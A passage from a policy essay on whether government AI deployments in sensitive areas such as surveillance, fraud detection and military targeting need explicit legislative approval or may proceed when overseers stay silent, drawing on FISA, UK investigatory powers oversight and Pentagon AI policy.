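The last step in the argument, from the loss of human resistance to a requirement for approval, needs more support. A soldier can refuse an unlawful order when it arrives, whereas Congress might approve a system years before anyone gives it one. Approval can replace the soldier's judgment only if the overseer tests how the system responds to such orders and allows its use only if it refuses them. O'Keefe partly addresses this by suggesting that Congress assess a system's "character", as senators do with a nominee. His proposed penalties for officials and vendors would also deter people only while the government still needs people to install its systems.

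3. Silence is weak evidence of consent.

The calculations for the fraud board support this for any overseer who reads few requests. Silence is stronger evidence that a board has no objection when the board reads every request and often objects.

But silence is also weak evidence of refusal, so the premise establishes default-deny only if these uses need consent. O'Keefe claims they do, and wants "the specific consent of the people's representatives" before the executive uses AI for functions that threaten life, liberty or property. Someone who thinks voters consented by electing the president will disagree, and statistics about silence can't resolve that disagreement.

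4. The requester has the information and the motive to seek an answer.

Under O'Keefe's scheme, an agency that needed approval would brief the committees during development and ask them which tests to run. He also thinks Congress could more easily judge claims about one system than write rules in advance for all systems.

The agency has a real motive but may lack the information. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the Pentagon relies on vendors' own benchmarks. Its Maven targeting system identified objects correctly 60% of the time in the most recent public test, in 2024, compared with 84% for human analysts. In the 2026 war with Iran, the military used Maven with Anthropic's Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's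 identifications in that campaign were correct.

An agency can't give Congress test results it doesn't have. A default-deny rule would at least give the agency a reason to run the tests, which it can do more easily than any overseer. The premise is more convincing in that form.

### Gridlock, partisan stalling and the cost of waiting

O'Keefe treats gridlock as perhaps the most compelling objection to his proposal. In March 2026, an analysis posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) predicted that Congress would find it very difficult to pass any major legislation that year. The analysis was about comprehensive AI regulation, which is a much bigger task than permitting one system, but both would require Congress to pass a law.

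O'Keefe replies that early Congresses controlled spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations, and that Congress is still closely involved in major defence purchases. He also finds it hard to imagine AI transforming the executive without disaster unless Congress strengthens its oversight. Yet he concedes that the new research office he proposes is unlikely to wake Congress from its "slumber".

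This reply shows that Congress could decide such requests and that someone should, but not that Congress would. The defence act is better evidence for his side, since Congress passes it every year, and Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act. Members could attach approvals to it, but a system might then wait most of a year, and a member who opposed an approval might have to vote against the whole act. A guaranteed vote on each request would answer the objection better and is compatible with default-deny.

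Gridlock is also an obstacle to adopting the scheme. Until Congress passes O'Keefe's ban, its failure to approve a system does not block that system. A Congress too divided to approve a useful system may also be too divided to pass the ban.

Partisan stalling is harder to fix. An opposition party that controlled one house could refuse every request or demand unrelated concessions. O'Keefe's research office would give members of each party advice they trust, but it wouldn't give them a reason to help the other party's president. When the president's party controls both houses, approval could become a formality. A filibuster could still block dangerous systems, but also useful ones.

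Waiting can also lead to deaths, if the system would have found a kidnapping victim or warned of an attack. Supporters of faster adoption mostly give less dramatic examples. Sankar (2026), in *The Last Supper Is Over*, complains that the Pentagon took 18 months to approve OpenAI's technology even for unclassified work. Sankar is an executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon, so he has an interest in faster approval. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* adds that AI could help write contracts in hours instead of weeks and predict when equipment will need maintenance.

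These delays do harm, but O'Keefe's ban would not apply to most such work. The objection is much stronger for an urgent request inside a protected area, such as a request to find an attacker who is still at large. O'Keefe's failure to describe an emergency procedure is a serious omission. But if one were added, measures approved under it could outlast the emergency. Rozenshtein imagines an AI-enabled attack on the power grid that ends within 48 hours, while the surveillance that the president ordered in response stays in place.

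### The argument for default-allow

The conclusion here is that an agency should be able to go ahead once its overseer has had a fair chance to object.

1. An elected executive answers for results.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a chain of command "from the American people through their elected President to the warfighter". Under NSPM-11, commanders and agency heads are responsible for protecting civil liberties. The January strategy calls for a single accountable leader for each of the Pentagon's seven priority AI projects. Sankar praises this arrangement for combining full control with full accountability.

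One named leader is easier to blame than a committee. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, notes that experts from both parties have long wanted humans in the chain of command to answer for military AI. But he also asks whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out such a policy. He and Nguyen both want Congress to stay involved. EPIC, a privacy group, dismisses the memorandum's promises about rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

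Voters can punish a president only for what they find out about, and a president in a second term can't run again. A person harmed by a breach of NSPM-11 also can't sue under it, because it includes the standard clause in presidential memoranda that creates no right enforceable against the government in court. Members of Congress are elected too, so the argument from elections gives the president a better claim against an appointed board than against the legislature.

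2. Most requests are routine.

The Pentagon's strategy aims to give AI models to three million civilian and military staff and to deploy new models within 30 days of public release. Much of their use will be ordinary office work. Congress could not vote on every use, and O'Keefe doesn't want it to.

But a low average risk is weak evidence that an unusual request is safe. If 99 requests are for drafting tools and one is for a system that selects targets, the low risk of the 99 is no reason to approve the other by default. Updates can also look more routine than they are, because a new model may behave differently from the one it replaces. Kane and Chaudhry suggest faster security approval for frequently updated models, while keeping a separate check on whether each model does its job. They cite a benchmark on which leading models gave invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual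 questions.

3. Overseers pay little for delay, so they delay too much.

Officials may lose their careers for approving a disastrous system but suffer nothing for delaying a useful one by a year. Defense Secretary Hegseth has tried to change this. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the Pentagon now treats barriers such as testing and security approval as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that Hegseth applied the same idea to delays in counter-drone requests in September. He also ordered a single process to cut security approval times for tested systems from months to days or weeks.

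Approvals are slow. Kane and Chaudhry write that permission to run a system on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and that in a mid-2026 survey no Pentagon decision-maker reported a wait of less than six months. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which focuses on AI safety, yet he and Kane call the removal of some barriers "long overdue". FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) argues that the Pentagon has historically failed at adopting technology, not at inventing it.

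Approval can be slow because overseers lack staff, even if they want to avoid delay. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half, and the department's Responsible AI Office has since lost people to buyouts. The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects, even though it had set up a board months earlier to waive internal rules.

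Even if overseers delay too much, a government can discourage delay without treating silence as approval, as Hegseth's counter-drone orders do. The agency is also biased, but toward acting too quickly, because it gets the benefit of speed while people outside it may bear much of the harm from a mistake.

4. Overseers keep the power to object in time and to stop the action later.

NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, takes this to mean that the government can cut off a system as soon as it goes wrong.

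However, the memorandum leaves the power to stop the system with the executive. Congress or a board would need its own legal power to do so, and a way to make the agency comply. Contracts are a poor substitute for that power, and Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate".

### When the right to object is worth little

A right to object is of little use against an action that is secret or already over. Rozenshtein uses the law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for AI that is part of a classified programme and that even its designers can't fully explain. Members of Congress may not know that such a system exists, and may not understand it if they do. Some cyber operations finish in milliseconds, before anyone could object. The right is more useful with a public system that works slowly, such as one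 that schedules building inspections.

Requesters can also send more requests than a reviewer can read. Managers of Maven say the system can now handle 5,000 targets in a day. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 208 people working eight-hour shifts, and the 1,000 targets from the first day of the Iran campaign would have taken 42. A large military could find that many people, but it could also have one person approve 1,000 targets in under six hours by spending 20 seconds on each.

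Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine, which reported that reviews took about that long for people in Gaza whom Israel's Lavender system had flagged as suspected militants. The system flagged some 37,000 people, and officers estimated its error rate at 10%. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. If the account is accurate, every case required human approval, yet that approval offered little protection, so default-deny alone does not solve the problem of volume.

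Accountability also requires that someone made the decision. Under default-allow, the agency head has at least chosen to proceed, but an overseer who did not respond has given no reasons that anyone could question.

The Pentagon's January strategy lists security approval, testing and contracting among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 comment from George Washington University's law school, argues that letting the Barrier Removal Board waive such requirements makes governance a negotiable exception rather than a baseline. The comment also warns that the department is losing the procurement staff who would have to use their judgment once the rules were gone. Tillipman, who teaches law at the university, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy mentions no compensating controls for the waivers.

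The complaint about exceptions goes a little too far, because the board can't waive a statute. A waiver is also better than a missed deadline, because someone made the decision and can be asked to defend it. The warning about staff is harder to answer. The Pentagon can tell its reviewers that they are free to object, but if the experts have left, the remaining reviewers may not be able to tell a dangerous request from a safe one.

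### One surveillance request, four kinds of silence

Suppose the fraud agency asks its five-member board for permission to add street-camera footage and phone-location data to its system, so it can follow suspects around a city. The board doesn't respond for 14 days. The following cases differ only in why the board was silent.

If all five members have read the request and agree with it, default-allow works as its supporters hope, since the board could have objected and chose not to. Default-deny causes a delay in this case, but the agency can shorten it by asking for a vote, since members who already agree need only a short meeting to hold one.

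If an overloaded board never opens the file, its members have only a formal power to object. Under default-deny, the agency might wait months while real fraud continues, but it has a reason to explain the request in person or support the board's case for more staff. Under default-allow, the agency has no such reason, and the suspects don't know about the request.

Suppose the members have studied the request and split, two in favour and two against, with the fifth willing to accept the cameras but not the location data. Their silence comes from disagreement about whether following the wrong people is worse than missing some fraud, not from the volume of requests or indifference to delay. Since either default lets two members prevail, the choice of default depends on which side should have to persuade a third. A default-deny supporter would put that burden on the agency because of what the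 agency could do to people. A default-allow supporter might say that the elected executive should get the benefit of the doubt.

Finally, the president may have fired three members and left their seats empty. Under default-allow, almost the only remaining check is the president's accountability to voters, since no one on the board can object with legal effect. Default-deny keeps the cameras off until the board has enough members again. But if the president has nominated three qualified people and a hostile Senate refuses to confirm them, default-deny would let the Senate block every request without considering any, while default-allow would let the agency go ahead without a working board.

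Unless the board's seats are vacant, the agency can't easily tell why it hasn't answered. Default-deny gives the agency a reason to find out, because a board that agrees can approve the request and an overloaded one may accept help. Under default-allow, the agency gets what it wants without knowing whether anyone has read the request. This is a strong reason to prefer default-deny for intrusive surveillance that can wait, but a much weaker one in an emergency, when the agency has no time to ask again.

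### Where the two sides really disagree

The disagreement between default-deny and default-allow is fairly narrow. O'Keefe shares the Pentagon's wish for ambitious use of AI in government, and both sides can accept that most requests are routine. Supporters of default-allow also don't have to claim that silence means consent, since they can hold that a fair chance to object is enough.

Supporters of the two defaults disagree about how often an overseer could stop a dangerous action in time. Testers could examine this for each use by measuring how soon a system could do serious harm and how long an outsider would take to notice and intervene. If a fraud detection system could send an accusation to a suspect's employer within an hour, a board that meets fortnightly could not prevent it. If the system only produced a monthly list for investigators to check, the board might have time to intervene.

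The two sides also disagree about how much protection disappears when AI replaces officials. Outside testers could give a system realistic unlawful orders and count its refusals. It is harder to find out how often soldiers and civil servants would have refused the same orders, because their survey answers may not match what they would do under pressure. Past leaks show that human conscience matters, but not how often it stops an order.

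The claim that a president answers to the voters rests partly on principle and partly on evidence. It is more convincing for a public system that voters can see and complain about than for classified surveillance that they may never discover. O'Keefe's protected uses include domestic intelligence, much of which is secret.

The dispute about delay is the easiest to study. If overseers are slow because they face no consequences for delay, penalties should speed them up. If they are short of staff, penalties will mostly make them careless. American drug approval can't show which is right, because the 1992 law gave the FDA both more reviewers and a financial reason to meet its deadlines. Hegseth's counter-drone orders could provide a cleaner test if approvals become faster in offices that have gained no staff and someone also tracks accidents.

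## Rules that combine the two defaults

A legislature can set different defaults for different requests. The FDA, for example, uses default-allow for drug trials and default-deny for drug sales. Other designs change the default over time or when a board loses members, or have someone else answer the request. Each fixes a weakness of using one fixed default, but also gives the agency or the board a new way to get around the rule.

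### A default for each class of action

The law could sort requests by how hard the action is to undo and how much it coerces people. If the board did not answer within 14 days, the fraud agency might be allowed to test its system on old records, because it could delete the results afterwards. It would still need three yes votes to link current records or open investigations. The board could then spend its time on requests where a mistake would do lasting harm.

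Some actions are harder to classify. An agency that freezes someone's benefits can pay the money back later, but by then the person may have missed the rent. Deleting an archive coerces nobody but is permanent. A safer rule would put an action in the strict class if it is either coercive or hard to undo. The law would also need to count small actions together, because looking up one purchase does little harm, but 10,000 lookups can produce a detailed profile of someone's life.

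The bigger problem is letting agencies grade the urgency of their own requests. British police forces and other public bodies do this when they request communications data, such as records of who called whom. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the UK's surveillance overseer, aims to answer the most urgent grade it handles within six working hours. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the share of requests in that grade more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, to 25%, which delayed routine requests. Inspectors found that some bodies were misusing the grades. After IPCO raised the problem with them, the share fell to 18% by November.

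Those bodies gained only a faster answer, whereas an agency that could act without one would have a stronger reason to misclassify its requests. If the board classified requests instead, each classification would be another request that it might not answer. As a workable compromise, the legislature could list the lenient classes, put everything else in the strict class, and have the board check a random sample of the requests that agencies treated as lenient.

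### Acting first in an emergency

Default-deny is hardest to defend when people could die during the wait. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a 1978 law on spying inside the United States, lets the attorney general authorise electronic surveillance in an emergency before a court approves it. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* requires the attorney general to inform a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. Without an order, the surveillance must stop when the agency has the information it wanted, when the judge refuses the order, or seven days after the authorisation, whichever comes first.

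Under FISA, a judge's silence therefore ends the surveillance. The urgent procedure in the EU's AI Act is weaker because it requires police to stop only after a refusal, and the emergency exception in Gillibrand's bill only postpones a notice to Congress. FISA also discourages late applications, because an attorney general who applies on the seventh day leaves the judge only hours to decide before the surveillance must stop.

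But agents still know what they heard in those seven days. If no order follows, nobody may use the information as evidence in a court or other official proceeding, and federal officials may not otherwise use what they learned about US citizens and permanent residents without consent. The attorney general can make an exception if the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury. The attorney general is also responsible for checking that officials obey these limits, despite having started the surveillance. emptywheel's *USA Freedumber Weakens FISC's Authority over Abuse of Emergency Queries* (2014), a post on a surveillance blog, called a similar ban for business records "pathetic".

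FISA has a stricter rule for foreigners who enter the United States while an agency is already monitoring them. The agency can continue for up to 72 hours if a gap would endanger someone's life. If it then gets neither an emergency authorisation nor a court order, it generally can't keep what it collected. A law for the fraud system could go further and require the agency to delete the linked records, the list of suspects and any model trained on them, and have someone outside the agency check the deletion.

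### How often governments use the emergency route

In March 2003, Attorney General John Ashcroft told senators that he had authorised more than 170 emergency searches since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Earlier attorneys general had authorised 47 in 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Expands Clandestine Surveillance Operations*. The rate had risen from about two a year to about 115. The attacks explain much of the increase, but Congress had also made the procedure easier to use by extending the time limit from 24 to 72 hours. It later extended the limit to seven days.

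In *The Attorney General's Report on Electronic Surveillance and Physical Search* (2007), the Department of Justice told Congress that over six months it had filed papers with the court on time after every emergency. The court approved all the applications or accepted the other papers. The U.S. Code requires reports to Congress to count these emergencies, but the number is blacked out in the public copy, so outsiders can't tell whether the perfect record covers a handful of cases or hundreds. That record might mean that attorneys general were careful, or that judges were reluctant to stop surveillance already under way.

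The court does not approve every FISA request as proposed. The Department of Justice (2026) reported that the court received 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches in 2025. The court modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three outright. These figures don't separate emergencies from ordinary requests.

The UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* has a similar procedure. Ministers and some senior officials can issue an urgent interception warrant without a judge's approval, but a judicial commissioner must then decide within a fixed period whether to approve it. Urgent warrants are a regular part of British surveillance, making up 9% of interception warrants and 19% of warrants to hack phones, computers and other equipment in 2024. Judicial commissioners refused 13 requests that year across all the powers they oversee, but the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office doesn't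 report how many of those were urgent.

The FBI ran a much looser version, most of which had no legal basis. After the 2001 attacks, it began sending phone companies letters that cited an emergency, asked for records at once and promised a subpoena later. Fine (2010), in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, told Congress that one FBI unit sent at least 722 of these letters between March 2003 and November 2006, covering more than 2,000 phone numbers. Many were sent when there was no emergency, and in most cases nobody had requested the promised subpoena. The companies had already handed over the records, so the FBI lost nothing by not following up with a subpoena. It later issued 11 improper blanket demands to cover past requests, and eventually deleted the records for nearly 20% of the numbers.

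FISA's seven-day limit avoids this failure because the surveillance has to stop if the paperwork never arrives. The limit would be less effective for a request for a single batch of records, which an agency can copy in minutes.

### Permission that runs out

Under ordinary deemed approval, one missed deadline can give an agency permission for years. If the board doesn't respond in time, the law could instead grant a 90-day provisional permission that ends unless the board votes yes. This would give an overloaded board more time and evidence from real use. The rule suits systems whose early mistakes the agency can correct, but it would be a poor one for the full fraud system, which could accuse thousands of people in 90 days.

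A board also finds it harder to refuse a system that is already running. By day 90, the agency may have moved staff to other jobs and signed a contract, and refusal would take away something people already rely on. The law could make refusal easier by banning long contracts and requiring the agency to keep its old procedure working until the board decides.

Explicit approvals can lapse too. FISA orders for surveillance of an American normally last up to 90 days, after which the government has to ask for an extension. The same judge should hear that request when feasible, which saves time but means the judge reconsiders their own decision. Congress extended the limit for foreigners acting as agents of a foreign power from 120 days to a year in 2024.

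In Britain, a judicial commissioner must approve any undercover police deployment that lasts beyond a year. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) counted 482 such renewals from 2020 to 2024 and no refusals. Police may be correcting or abandoning weak operations beforehand, because inspectors examine each one before the commissioner decides. But there would also be no refusals if approval were a routine formality. IPCO still welcomed a new rule that certain secret orders to telecoms companies expire after two years unless renewed, because orders that rarely change might otherwise escape its attention.

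Renewals also take up the board's time. If agencies start 20 systems a year and run each for five years, one-year permissions produce 100 requests a year, about all that a board studying two a week can handle. Six-month permissions would produce 200. A permission must also end on time even if a renewal request is pending. Otherwise, the agency and the board could leave the request undecided for years, as PacifiCorp and the states did with the Klamath dams.

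### Forced votes and substitute decision-makers

The law could require the board to hold a recorded vote by day 14. This would deal with members who agree but see no need to meet, and with those who want to avoid blame. If the duty raised each member's participation from 60% to 90%, a full board whose members all agreed would fail to produce three votes only 1% of the time, instead of 32%. Congress did something similar when it guaranteed that members could force a vote on each of President Carter's reorganisation plans.

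A member can still vote without reading the request, just as many pilots and software testers approved actions without noticing the danger. Requiring a vote also can't fill an empty seat or guarantee that three members will agree. The law therefore needs to name someone, such as a court or a substitute official, to decide when the vote fails.

In Britain, intercepting the communications of a member of Parliament requires the prime minister's approval. The UK Parliament's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (2024) lets another minister give that approval in urgent cases if the prime minister is unable to decide. That minister can't be the one who is issuing the warrant. A prime minister who is able to decide but would rather not is still responsible for the decision.

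The prime minister also chooses the substitute. In the provisions on hacking, the UK Parliament requires the substitute to be a secretary of state who knows enough about operations to decide, and lets the prime minister cancel the appointment. That makes sense when a minister stands in for the prime minister. But if a president could appoint and dismiss the fraud board's substitute in the same way, the president could use the substitute to bypass the board.

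An independent substitute can still distort the board's votes. Two supporters on the board gain from a deadlock if a panel of judges usually approves systems that the board would refuse, and opponents gain from one if the panel is stricter than the board. Drawing the panel by lot after the board has voted would make the panel's decision harder to predict.

### Changing the default when seats are empty

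A law might use default-allow while the board is working but switch to default-deny when the board has too few members. A president who wants the fraud system approved would then gain nothing by firing three members. If the law switched in the other direction, firing them would lead to automatic approval.

The switch from default-allow to default-deny has to depend on how many seats are filled, not on who attends a meeting. Otherwise one opponent on a three-member board could trigger it by skipping the meeting. If the switch happens only when fewer than three seats are filled, the president can keep exactly three filled, and a single absence will then stop the board from blocking anything. A threshold of four seats would make this harder for the president.

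A hostile Senate could exploit this rule by refusing to confirm anyone. Temporary members, such as retired judges who take over vacant seats after 60 days, would reduce that risk. Requests to investigate the executive would still have to go elsewhere, for example straight to a court.

### Fewer requests or more reviewers

If the board can study two requests a week and has 14 days for each, it can keep up with four open requests at a time. The law could cap open requests at four across all agencies and make agencies wait to file more. As long as the board kept working, no request would then expire unread because of a backlog.

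Agencies would respond by bundling several uses into one request, so the law would need to define what counts as one system and one purpose. Agencies would also compete for the four places. Under default-deny, the board could block everyone by leaving four requests undecided. Under default-allow, each place opens again after 14 days, but an agency might fill the queue with trivial requests to keep a rival out.

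More reviewers would help without limiting anyone. In Britain, applications for communications data rose by 31.5% between 2020 and the end of 2024, yet the home secretary cut IPCO's budget by about 4% for 2025–26. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer inspections or longer waits for police. The home secretary also issues many of the warrants that IPCO's commissioners review. A law that set an overseer's budget by the number and difficulty of requests would protect that budget from the officials it oversees, but it would also give the overseer a reason to prefer a system that generates many requests.

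AI could also help reviewers by finding the purchase records in the annex of a 900-page file, comparing a request with earlier ones, and listing the questions the agency hasn't answered. If a tool that reads everything helps an overloaded board block half the harmful requests, the board does as well as if its members had carefully read half of all requests.

The improvement may not last, because an agency that knows which tool the board uses can redraft its request until the tool finds nothing wrong. And if members read only the tool's summary, they can approve a request without judging it themselves. IPCO began exploring AI tools in late 2024 and says it will not hand its decisions over to them. For the fraud board, the law could require members to read certain parts themselves, such as the list of records and the worst test result. That would limit how many requests the board could approve,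 but would ensure that a member had looked at the main risks before each approval.

### Making silent members explain themselves

FERC's commissioners must put their views on the record when a tie lets an electricity rate take effect. A law could require the same of any fraud board member who hasn't voted by day 14, whatever the reason.

Under default-allow, an overseer may let a slightly harmful request through because silence takes no effort. If the overseer must explain any silence, and explaining takes as much effort as answering, it is better for them to block any harmful request. A duty to explain only silence also doesn't favour approval or refusal, whereas the Pentagon's counter-drone memo penalises refusals too.

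This works only if the explanation takes real effort. Otherwise, a member could write "I have not completed my review" every time, which would also be of little use to a court. The law could require members to answer specific questions, such as whether they opened the file, what information is missing and when they will vote. For secret surveillance, the answers could go to a legislative committee instead of the public.

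The table compares the designs.

| Design | Cause of silence it handles best | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A default for each class | Overload | The agency puts a dangerous request in a lenient class |
| Emergency start with an automatic stop | Overload when waiting is dangerous | The agency gets what it wants before the stop |
| Provisional permission that lapses | Overload | People come to rely on the system, and renewal becomes routine |
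| Forced vote | Agreement, or fear of blame | Members vote without reading |
| Substitute decision-maker | Deadlock or empty seats | One side causes a deadlock to reach a friendlier substitute |
| Default that changes with empty seats | Empty seats | Someone keeps the board just above the threshold |
| Limit on open requests | Overload | Agencies bundle requests, or the board leaves the queue full |
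| AI help for reviewers | Overload | Members approve a summary |
| Published reasons for silence | Fear of blame | Members publish stock phrases |

### The fraud board under three of these designs

Separate classes, an emergency start and a forced vote with a substitute look most promising for the fraud board. They deal with different causes of silence, and one law could contain all three.

With separate classes, the agency would have an incentive to define "test" too broadly. For example, it could test the system on last month's records, which concern people it could still investigate. The law could limit tests to closed cases and keep the results from investigators. The board could also put any request it disliked in the strict class and then ignore it, which would block the system without a vote. A right to court review of the classification would help prevent this.

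The emergency start would matter if the agency learned on a Monday that a fraud ring planned to move its money abroad on Friday. The agency's head could notify the board, switch the system on for named suspects and run it for seven days. If the board hadn't cast three yes votes by then, the agency would have to stop the system and delete the results. An overloaded board might reasonably review this request first.

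The agency's best way around the limit would be to declare a new emergency the following week, as presidents have done with the 60-day limit on war. The law could allow only one emergency start for the same suspects and facts, and require the tax office to cut off access to the records on day seven. Board members who opposed the system could wait for it to stop and never explain why they had ended an investigation that might be justified. If the evidence was strong, the agency could ask a court for an ordinary warrant against the suspects instead.

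The forced vote would help most when a board is split two to two and the fifth member objects only to the purchase records. If the law required a vote on those records first, the fifth member and the two opponents could remove them from the request. The fifth member could then join the two supporters to approve the rest, three votes to two. The agency would have an answer on day 14, and the public would know who had made the decision.

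If only two seats were filled, the request would go to a panel of judges, and the system would stay off until they decided. The agency would gain from the empty seats only if it expected the panel to be more likely to approve the system than a full board. Board members could also use the panel to avoid blame, by abstaining on every controversial system. Publishing each member's abstentions would expose this habit, and the law could remove members who abstained too often.
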